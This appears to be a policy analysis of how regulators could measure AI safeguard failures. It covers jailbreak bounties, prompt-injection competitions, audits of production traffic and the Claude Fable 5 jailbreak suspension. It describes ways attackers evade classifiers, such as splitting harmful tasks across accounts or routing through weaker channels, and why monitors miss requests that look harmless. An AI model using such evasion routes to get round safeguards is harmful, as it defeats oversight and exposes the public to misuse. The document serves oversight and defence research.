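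Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the cost as infinite when an attack never reached the halfway point within ten queries. *TRACE*'s formula likewise divides by zero when no attack succeeds. Both measures would be useful for tracking a model like Grok 4.5 from quarter to quarter, but for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol they would need a lower bound like FAR.AI's, and that bound would rise with each failed attack.

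## Bug bounties and public red-teaming competitions

FAR.AI's simulated attackers could use only the techniques in its toolkit. People who enter a bug bounty or a public competition can try any technique the rules allow. A large programme attracts hundreds of them, far more than AISI could employ. Organisers usually publish a total, such as the number of successful attacks, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part, how long they spent and what rules they followed.

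### How a jailbreak bounty works

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had typical terms. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and took applications from others, who gave their affiliation, track record and a short plan. Testers had to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would win $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would win $10,000. Everyone had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, responses and findings.

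OpenAI has since changed these terms. The challenge in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions instead of ten. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A regulator couldn't directly compare the results of the two challenges, because a shorter one is easier to pass if the questions are equally hard. A jailbreak with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would have an 11% chance of working on all ten and a 33% chance of working on all five.

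Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes for other firms. People accepted into Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* can report universal jailbreaks at any time. They get free access to the same model and classifiers that protect Anthropic's most advanced public system, whereas a real attacker would have to pay.

### Anthropic's results

The most detailed published results come from a bounty on an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively took part. Over two months, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as answers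 from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report met that standard on more than five questions. However, the system was unusually strict and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about any system a company could sell.

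Anthropic also excluded one apparent universal jailbreak because a set-up error had let the system keep sending text for a short time after a classifier flagged it. Excluding it makes sense in a study of classifiers, but a regulator who wanted to know whether harmful help reached the user would probably count it as a full failure.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a similar system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat exchanges with it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, so the number of successes is four, two or one, depending on the definition. Anthropic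 paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic ran another external bounty before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company as saying that participants found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. This is weak evidence of improvement over the 2025 demonstration, which found one in 3,700 hours. If universal jailbreaks were still as hard to find as they were then, 1,000 hours of testing would find none about 76% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 hours rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak every 333 hours.

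### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan and AISI ran a much larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and that more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and the organisers offered $171,800 in prizes.

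Only some of these attempts resemble misuse by a model's own user. Many used instructions hidden in outside material, and many aimed to leak private data. Direct requests to an agent for prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams, succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 27.1% for hidden instructions of all kinds.

Many of the 62,000 successful attempts probably exploited the same weaknesses, although AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), called them "62,000 vulnerabilities" in *Our 2025 year in review*. There were at most 968 combinations of model and scenario, so there were at least 64 successes per combination on average. The organisers awarded some prizes for the total number of successes, which gave anyone with a working attack a reason to reuse it. They later built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the results, using a stricter judge and taking up to five attacks per combination.

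Gray Swan now holds a similar competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, all about prompt injection. That schedule would suit quarterly reporting, but the organisers plan new scenarios for each round, so results from different rounds aren't directly comparable.

Comparisons within a round are more reliable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a round with 464 participants and 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and showed no clear relationship with the number of attackers. Newer models have replaced both of those models. A regulator could use the same method to compare firms' current systems, but would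 need a version that tests misuse instead of prompt injection.

### Choosing a denominator

The nine reports that answered more than six questions in Anthropic's first bounty give very different rates depending on the denominator:

| Nine reports divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 405 people invited | 1 for every 45 people |
| 183 active participants | 1 for every 20 people |
| 113 reports | 1 in 13 |
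| 4,720 hours | 1 every 524 hours |
| $95,000 paid | 1 for every $10,600 |

The number of people invited is the easiest to inflate, since a firm can invite hundreds who never log in. Counting only active participants helps, but the firm has to define "active". Anthropic counted people who had sent at least 15 queries and whom the classifiers had blocked at least three times. That rule would leave out a tester who got past the classifiers without being blocked. The public demonstration had 339 participants, and the same number passed the first question, so Anthropic apparently didn't count people who failed it. Including them would lower the share who finished to below 1.2%.

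The number of reports depends on what people choose to submit. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to send it to the judge. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. A firm that published only the rate per submission would make its safeguards appear to fail four times as often. The two rates would be equal if participants submitted every attempt.

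Hours are probably the best of these denominators because they come closest to measuring effort. They are still uncertain because programmes rarely supervise participants. Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs and checked them against the hours participants reported. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, or one strong report every 360 to 824 hours.

The amount a bounty pays out is a poor measure of what an attack costs. The $95,000 Anthropic paid comes to about $20 per hour worked, far less than most specialists would charge, because many participants work for nothing in the hope of a prize. The reward on offer may be a better measure. If anyone could claim $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody did for a year, the people capable of finding one probably thought it would take more than $50,000 worth of effort. This inference is weaker for a private programme,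 because some capable people may not be admitted or may refuse to sign the NDA.

### How the count can change when the safeguards don't

Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so twice as many equally active participants would have produced about twice as many successes. A regulator who ranked firms by raw counts of successes would penalise those that invited the most scrutiny.

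The size of the reward affects who takes part. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, so a researcher with the right skills might look for ordinary software flaws instead of a $50,000 biology jailbreak. Anthropic added prizes on the third day of its demonstration, and the four successes came on the last two days. The prizes may have attracted better attackers, or the participants may have needed more time.

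Strict rules reduce the count, and so does anything that leads researchers to take their findings elsewhere. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X because they don't want to sign an NDA. Others might sell them. A firm's count could therefore fall because its safeguards improved or because researchers stopped reporting to it.

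Duplicates inflate the count of successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of attacks on the same model and scenario, but slightly altered copies remained. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These would count as 63 successes but only one distinct method.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

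Duplicates are also useful. If two groups search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings can show roughly how many flaws both groups missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For safeguards, the formula is:

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by group A × flaws found by group B) ÷ flaws found by both

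Suppose group A finds 20 flaws and group B finds 15, including 10 that A also found. B found half of the flaws that A found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. Since B found 15, the estimated total is 30. Together the groups found 25 different flaws, leaving about 5 unfound. If they had only 3 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 unfound.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose that a system has 20 easy flaws, which each group has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each group has a 5% chance of finding. Each group would find about 21 flaws, and the two groups would have about 13 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula would estimate a total of about 34 flaws instead of 120, so the groups would think they had missed about 5 when they had missed about 91.

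Jailbreaks probably vary this much. In Anthropic's first bounty, four reports got an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got an answer to the easiest. People also learn from the same public jailbreaks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the groups specialised in different techniques, the overlap would be smaller and the estimate too high. Both groups would have to test the same unchanged system, because if the developer fixed A's findings before B started, there would be no overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

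The estimate also depends on which findings count as the same. Dziemian and colleagues grouped attacks by the similarity of their wording, so two people who exploited one weakness in different words could end up in separate groups. That would reduce the measured overlap and make the estimate too high. A regulator could ask developers to count two findings as the same if a single fix stops both, though some fixes are much broader than others.

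Bounty rules can prevent firms from collecting the data needed for overlap estimates. In its separate programme for software security flaws, Anthropic rewards only the first report when several people find the same flaw. This avoids paying twice but gives later finders little reason to report. A regulator who wanted these estimates would have to require firms to record duplicates, and perhaps to pay a small amount for them. Even then, the method would work only for narrower jailbreaks, because programmes that find one universal jailbreak or none have too few findings to compare.

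### Disputes over reporting channels

A bounty count includes only the failures that people can report and the firm accepts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that both reporting and acceptance are too restricted. In August 2026 they wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with clear routes for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI and other developers, writes that firms listen to it but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act.

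Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a public form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that researchers outside the private bounties have nowhere safe to report chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreaks is therefore too broad. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, alongside a draft severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise this programme because anyone can report without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. But it doesn't pay for reports, which may put off people who could earn money elsewhere.

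Firms have good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, since anyone could use one published before a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to restrictions that continue after the danger has passed. Anthropic's private bounty, for example, forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful responses secret but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set waiting period ends. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected firms. Their case is persuasive, particularly for statistics, because an attacker would learn very little from the number of jailbreaks a firm received last quarter, and a regulator could receive that number in confidence.

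Google relies on reporting tools inside its products instead of a disclosure programme because it believes that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. When they tried Google's tools, they could complain about a particular response but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. Counts from such a tool would measure users' complaints and couldn't be compared with another firm's count of confirmed jailbreaks.

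Disputes about severity can change a firm's count of failures. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The hacker would presumably have reported one failure to a regulator and Anthropic none. Worry about lawsuits may also give firms a reason not to acknowledge reports at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help people suing the developer.

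Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them against a common standard and publish totals for each model, including how long firms take to fix problems. Software security has had such a coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988, and university researchers released a tool in July 2026 that sends it reports about AI. An independent body could stop firms from lowering their counts by rejecting valid reports. Publicity and reward size would still affect how many people look for problems, so the totals would still need an estimate of the hours spent searching. The time taken to fix a confirmed jailbreak would be easier to compare, as long as it was measured from when the researcher sent the report, not from when the firm accepted it.

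## Production traffic: counting failures among real users

Any real attackers are among a firm's own users, so the firm's records contain the events a regulator most wants to count. A failure rate based on those records would not depend on how closely testers, such as people who enter bounties, resemble criminals. But the records mainly show what the safeguards caught. If a user got harmful help and nobody flagged it, the exchange looks like millions of ordinary ones.

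A firm can count the requests it blocked, the requests it sent to a weaker model, the accounts it banned, and the cases of misuse its investigators found later. Only the last is a count of full failures, and it leaves out every failure the investigators didn't find.

### What the published counts measure

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Customers can use that figure to estimate how often a weaker model will answer them. It is a poor measure of misuse, because Anthropic had chosen to block most requests about biology and chemistry, and nearly all of those presumably came from people with ordinary reasons for asking. A count of fallbacks to a weaker model can also leave out some blocks, because Anthropic now blocks certain requests to the Fable models, such as attempts to extract the model's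 reasoning, without passing them to another model.

The intervention rate for Fable 5's safeguards isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate of the two-stage Constitutional Classifiers, because the first counts sessions and the second counts single queries. This difference can account for much of the gap between the rates, which is up to a hundredfold. If every session contained 20 requests, and each request had an independent 0.26% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 5% of sessions would include at least one trigger. The systems also differ in scope. The Constitutional Classifiers cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's safeguards also cover hacking and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.

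The two generations of Constitutional Classifiers are just as hard to compare. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, and those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to all four types of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.05% is the share of queries refused in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on production traffic and put the older one at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

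The 0.05% refusal rate counts every refusal, whether or not the query was harmful. If harmful queries are very rare, nearly all the refusals were mistakes, so the figure is probably close to the false-positive rate. The probe that screens all traffic in the same system flagged about 5.5% of it as suspicious, 110 times as much as the system refused. A firm could truthfully report either number as "suspicious requests detected".

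Changes in the number of fallbacks over time are just as hard to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its classifier, which cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, but it gave no miss rate. Suppose a firm's biology fallbacks fall from 1,000,000 to 150,000, and 100 of the original million were for harmful requests. The new total would be about 150,000 whether the new classifier caught all 100 or none of them. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a regulator would also need the date of every change.

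A rise in blocks can be good or bad, since either more attempted misuse or a stricter setting can cause it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. OpenAI says it chose a more conservative approach, which can also get in the way of legitimate users.

Counts of banned accounts depend on enforcement policy. OpenAI may monitor a risky account more closely, restrict it or ask the user to apply for vetted access, and it keeps suspensions and bans for more worrying cases. Its thresholds differ between products and change over time. One person with ten accounts can also produce ten bans.

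### Why a random audit finds almost nothing

Suppose a firm handles a billion requests in a quarter, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its safeguards catch 950 of the harmful requests and flag 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Not flagged | 50 | About 999 million | About 999 million |
| Total | 1,000 | About 1 billion | 1 billion |

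The safeguard misses 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests, a miss rate of 5%. Only about one flag in a thousand is correct, because harmful requests are so rare. Their share of all requests, which statisticians call the base rate, is one in a million. With a billion harmless requests, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces a million false flags.

The firm can't calculate its miss rate from its records, because it knows only the totals in the right-hand column. People would have to check the flagged requests to learn how many were harmful, and search the 999 million unflagged ones to learn how many harmful requests got through. A random audit of a million unflagged requests would find 0.05 misses on average, so about 19 audits in 20 would find none. At one minute per request, each audit would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

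An audit that finds no misses would also prove very little. By the rule of three, finding none in a million requests is consistent with up to 3 per million, or about 3,000 in all the unflagged traffic. With 950 harmful requests caught, the miss rate could be as high as 76%. A firm could therefore truthfully report a clean audit even if its safeguards missed most harmful requests.

Suppose the firm attracts new customers and its harmless traffic doubles. The same 50 harmful requests get through and the miss rate is still 5%, but misses per billion requests fall from 50 to 25. A regulator who divided misses by all requests would credit the firm with better safeguards when only its traffic had grown.

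Dividing by known harmful requests is better, but the result depends on how hard the firm looks for misses. If its investigators find 10 of the 50 misses, the firm will report a miss rate of 10 ÷ 960, or about 1%. If it hires more investigators and they find 20, the reported rate will roughly double even though the safeguards haven't changed. A regulator who penalised that increase would give the firm a reason to stop looking.

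### How online platforms measure banned content

Social media companies have a similar problem and address it by estimating prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules. Facebook samples content views, and reviewers label the content. It counts views instead of posts because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Its first figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 or 11 views per 10,000. YouTube uses a similar measure and reported 16 to 18 rule-breaking views per 10,000 for the last quarter of that year.

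Sampling works well when about 10 in every 10,000 views are of content that breaks the rules. A sample of 100,000 views will then contain about 100 violations, which gives a margin of error of about 20%. But if safeguards miss 50 requests in a billion, a sample of 100,000 requests would contain only 0.005 misses on average. Facebook has had the same problem with some of its rarest categories, such as terrorist content, and has published only an upper bound on their prevalence.

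OpenAI has used sampled traffic to forecast how a new model will behave. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and used automated labels to find replies that broke its policies. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real replies. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger in rarer categories.

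These forecasts would suit regular reporting on common harms, if used with care. OpenAI compared the two models at a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so up to about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. The forecasts also describe the model's own replies, not what gets past the other safeguards. Most importantly, they measure prevalence, which would fall if fewer users asked for harassing messages, even if the model were just as willing to write them. OpenAI also sampled only users who let it use their data to improve its models, so someone planning a crime can avoid being sampled by opting out.

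The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services, except small firms, to publish a content moderation report at least once a year. If they use automated moderation, the report must include indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. AI regulators would do well to copy the language breakdown, because a safety classifier trained mostly on English could miss more misuse in other languages.

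The Act gives no formula for the error rate. A platform could use the share of automated removals that it reverses on appeal, but this ignores banned content that the system never flagged and can greatly understate wrongful removals. If users of the hypothetical AI firm successfully appealed 1% of its million false flags, the firm would report an error rate of 1%, although 99.9% of its flags were wrong.

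For common harms such as scams, an AI developer could copy the platforms' sampling methods almost unchanged. For help with biological weapons, any random sample small enough to review would probably contain no misses, so the developer has to look where misses are more likely or create harmful test cases.

### Finding rare misses

One solution is to collect known cases. OpenAI tests its misuse monitors on borderline and high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hasn't seen in production. This provides plenty of harmful cases, but the real ones were included because somebody noticed them, so a monitor could do well on the whole collection and still miss kinds of requests that nobody has noticed.

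The result also depends on who chose the cases. In OpenAI's biology test, GPT-6 Astra responded unsafely to 0.2% of severe requests without help from the classifiers, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In SecureBio's test, Astra with its safeguards on failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8% for Sol. Some of those answers were probably not dangerous, since SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that unrefused answers can vary in risk. Anthropic has published a much narrower figure for Fable 5, reporting that its retrained cyber classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that led to the model's suspension, but neither this figure nor the others are miss rates for live traffic.

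Auditors can get a better estimate by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold, so auditors can concentrate on requests that scored just below it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one million unflagged requests scored close to the threshold and contained 40 of the 50 misses. Auditors who read 100,000 of these requests would expect to find four misses, which they would multiply by ten to get an estimate of 40. With only four misses found, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 102.

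The other 10 misses are among the remaining 998 million requests. If the auditors also read 100,000 of those, they would almost certainly find no misses, and could rule out only totals above about 30,000. If they did find one, they would estimate a total of nearly 10,000. Weighted sampling can therefore measure how often a classifier narrowly misses harmful requests, but it reveals very little about harmful requests that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Those may be the more important failures, because a good jailbreak can make a harmful request look harmless.

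A second detector can find harmful requests that the first one missed. If their errors are independent, the first detector's miss rate can be estimated as the share of the second's confirmed finds that the first missed. Suppose the first detector misses 5% of 1,000 harmful requests, and the second finds 800 of the 1,000. If the first caught 760 of those 800, the estimated miss rate is 40 ÷ 800, or 5%, which is correct. But if both detectors tend to miss the same requests, the first might have caught 790 of the 800, and the estimate would be 1.25%, a quarter of the true rate. Estimates of undiscovered flaws based on the overlap between two groups of bounty hunters have the same problem.

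Detectors that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe of the model's internal activity with two classifiers, each a separate language model, on a collection of red-team attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. However, the researchers trained all three on the same kind of data. Their finished system also combines the probe's score with a classifier's, so a firm that used it would need a third detector for an independent check.

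People would still have to confirm what the second detector found, because with a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would produce about a million false flags. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but would also find fewer misses. Evidence from outside the firm, such as a police inquiry or a warning from another developer, is probably more independent than any second classifier, but it may provide only a few cases a year.

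Planted test requests avoid the base-rate problem, because the auditor knows which requests are harmful. Airports test their screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and measuring how often screeners miss them. An auditor could send 1,000 harmful requests from ordinary accounts without telling the staff who run the safeguards. If 50 got harmful answers, the miss rate for planted requests would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.8% to 6.5%. Reading a million real requests would cost much more and give a far less precise estimate.

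Unlike most scripted tests, planted requests go through the whole live service, including account checks and human review, so they could reveal faults such as the set-up error in Anthropic's first bounty, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. The auditor could also record how many harmful requests each account made before the firm banned it.

The main weakness of planted requests is that they may not resemble real ones. If attackers are more skilful than the auditor, the true miss rate will be higher than the measured one, however many requests the auditor plants. Auditors could make the test more realistic by basing each quarter's planted requests on misses that weighted sampling found in the previous quarter. They would also have to vary the accounts and wording they use so that the firm didn't learn to recognise planted requests.

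A planted request that gets past the safeguards could produce dangerous instructions, so auditors would need questions that the safeguards should block but whose answers wouldn't help an attacker much. Sharma and colleagues chose such questions for Anthropic's first bounty. The firm would also have to leave planted requests out of its other statistics, because in the example, 1,000 of them would double the number of harmful requests.

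### Missing records and divided tasks

Reviewing past traffic requires stored records, but some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none. Classifiers can still block these customers' requests in real time, but nobody can audit the exchanges afterwards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required records to be stored for 30 days for its most capable models, including for customers whose records it previously did not store.

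Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes an exception for eligible customers, who can temporarily use the Fable models without storage for their own internal business applications. Anthropic plans to move them to a system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated monitoring will send flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. This protects confidential data but leaves the customer to decide which flags were real. A regulator who wanted to count confirmed misuse would have to get those decisions from customers, and a bank might be reluctant to report that one of its employees had misused a model.

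With traffic retained for only thirty days, an auditor who arrived at the end of a quarter could sample only the last month, so sampling would have to continue throughout the quarter. If the police discovered a crime three months after the attacker used the model, the exchange would usually be gone unless an automated system had flagged it at the time.

When customers use a model through another company's cloud, some traffic could be reported twice and some not at all unless the regulator specified which company reports each request. Amazon or Google keeps the stored data when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, but Anthropic handles the data itself when they use its own platform on Amazon's cloud. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with it on their own computers.

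An attacker can also divide a task so that no single request counts as a failure. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful workflow across several sessions, accounts or products. Suppose an attacker splits a project into 40 innocent-looking requests and sends them from eight accounts. The firm would record one failure if it counted by project, but none if it counted by request.

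To count projects, a developer has to work out which accounts belong together. This is especially hard when a business builds its own product on the developer's model, because thousands of people may use the model through one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user, but this helps only if they do so. An attacker who uses models from several developers is even harder to track, because no single developer has all the records.

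Planted requests can also test these gaps. If some customers and cloud companies cooperated, an auditor could send the same requests through a direct account, a cloud service and a customer whose traffic the developer doesn't store, then split some tasks across several accounts. If the safeguards missed 5% of requests from direct accounts but 20% through another route, the 5% would greatly understate the risk, because a determined attacker would choose the weaker route.

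## A reported jailbreak: the Claude Fable 5 suspension and severity scales

People outside a firm may report only a few failures a year, but a single report can have large consequences. In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone for almost three weeks. The government and the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no common scale for judging it. AI companies have since proposed severity scales, which could let a regulator weight failures by severity instead of only counting them.

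### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in that defensive work, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

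The findings reached US officials within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials heard researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On June 12 the department barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

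CNAS quotes the administration as calling the finding a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence". Most of the public detail about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was minor.

Mythos 5 returned first, despite its weaker safeguards. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress". Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a public statement that appears in Enterprise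 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick credited joint work to "analyze and approve Fable 5" but did not say how severe the jailbreak had been.

### Whether it was a failure

Anthropic's case that the jailbreak was minor depends on a comparison with other models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had done only routine defensive work.

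Anthropic had made a similar argument a few days earlier, when it dismissed the jailbreak claimed by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. The company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. In its view, the hacker had only bypassed the model's own refusals, and the separate classifiers still worked. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information.

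The number of failures in these two incidents depends on the definition, even if Anthropic is right about all the facts:

| What counts as a failure | Pliny the Liberator | Amazon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past any safeguard | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Getting past the classifiers | No | Yes | 1 |
| Getting help that weaker models and public sources don't offer | No | No | 0 |

The zero is the least certain of these totals. Anthropic did not report how many tries the other models had or how much guidance its testers gave them. A model can recognise a flaw much more easily if someone has already pointed it to the right part of the program. Amazon's examples also show only the minimum that the technique could unlock. If the researchers stopped once they had demonstrated the bypass, the technique may also have been able to expose harder vulnerabilities.

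How to score the exploit code is also debatable. Security staff write such code to prove that a flaw is real, so it may well have been harmless here. But exploit development is among the high-risk uses that Anthropic intends its classifiers to block, so a strict scorer could reasonably record a breach of the main boundary, not just of the safety margin around it.

A count that requires uplift also takes longer to produce. Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models 18 days after the government's order. CNAS proposes a standing process run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity, which could range from a simple fix to identity checks or a shutdown. In June,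 such a process might have shown whether the jailbreak gave uplift before the model went offline, or soon afterwards.

The two counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a firm's safeguards are meant to block 300 requests in a test and they miss 15, of which 2 give real uplift. The firm then widens its safety margin to cover 600 of the test's requests. The safeguards now miss 30, twice as many as before, but only 1 gives uplift. A regulator would want both counts, because the plain count shows whether safeguards work as the firm intended, while the uplift count tracks public risk more closely.

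### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic reports the new classifier's block rate of over 99% only for "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". It adds that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The denominator is presumably attempts at that technique, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or what was requested. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% get through, it would need about 300 attempts with no failures, or about 475 with one.

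The figure has gained credibility as others repeated it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in a security newsletter, states that CAISI independently verified it. Anthropic itself says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the old safeguards too, so it is not evidence that the fix worked.

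Anthropic trained the classifier to target the reported behaviour, so its high score on the original technique is unsurprising and may not hold for variants. A regulator could ask outside testers to write 200 variants after the training had finished. If 30 got through, the miss rate on variants would be 15%, and the published figure of over 99% for the original technique would still be correct.

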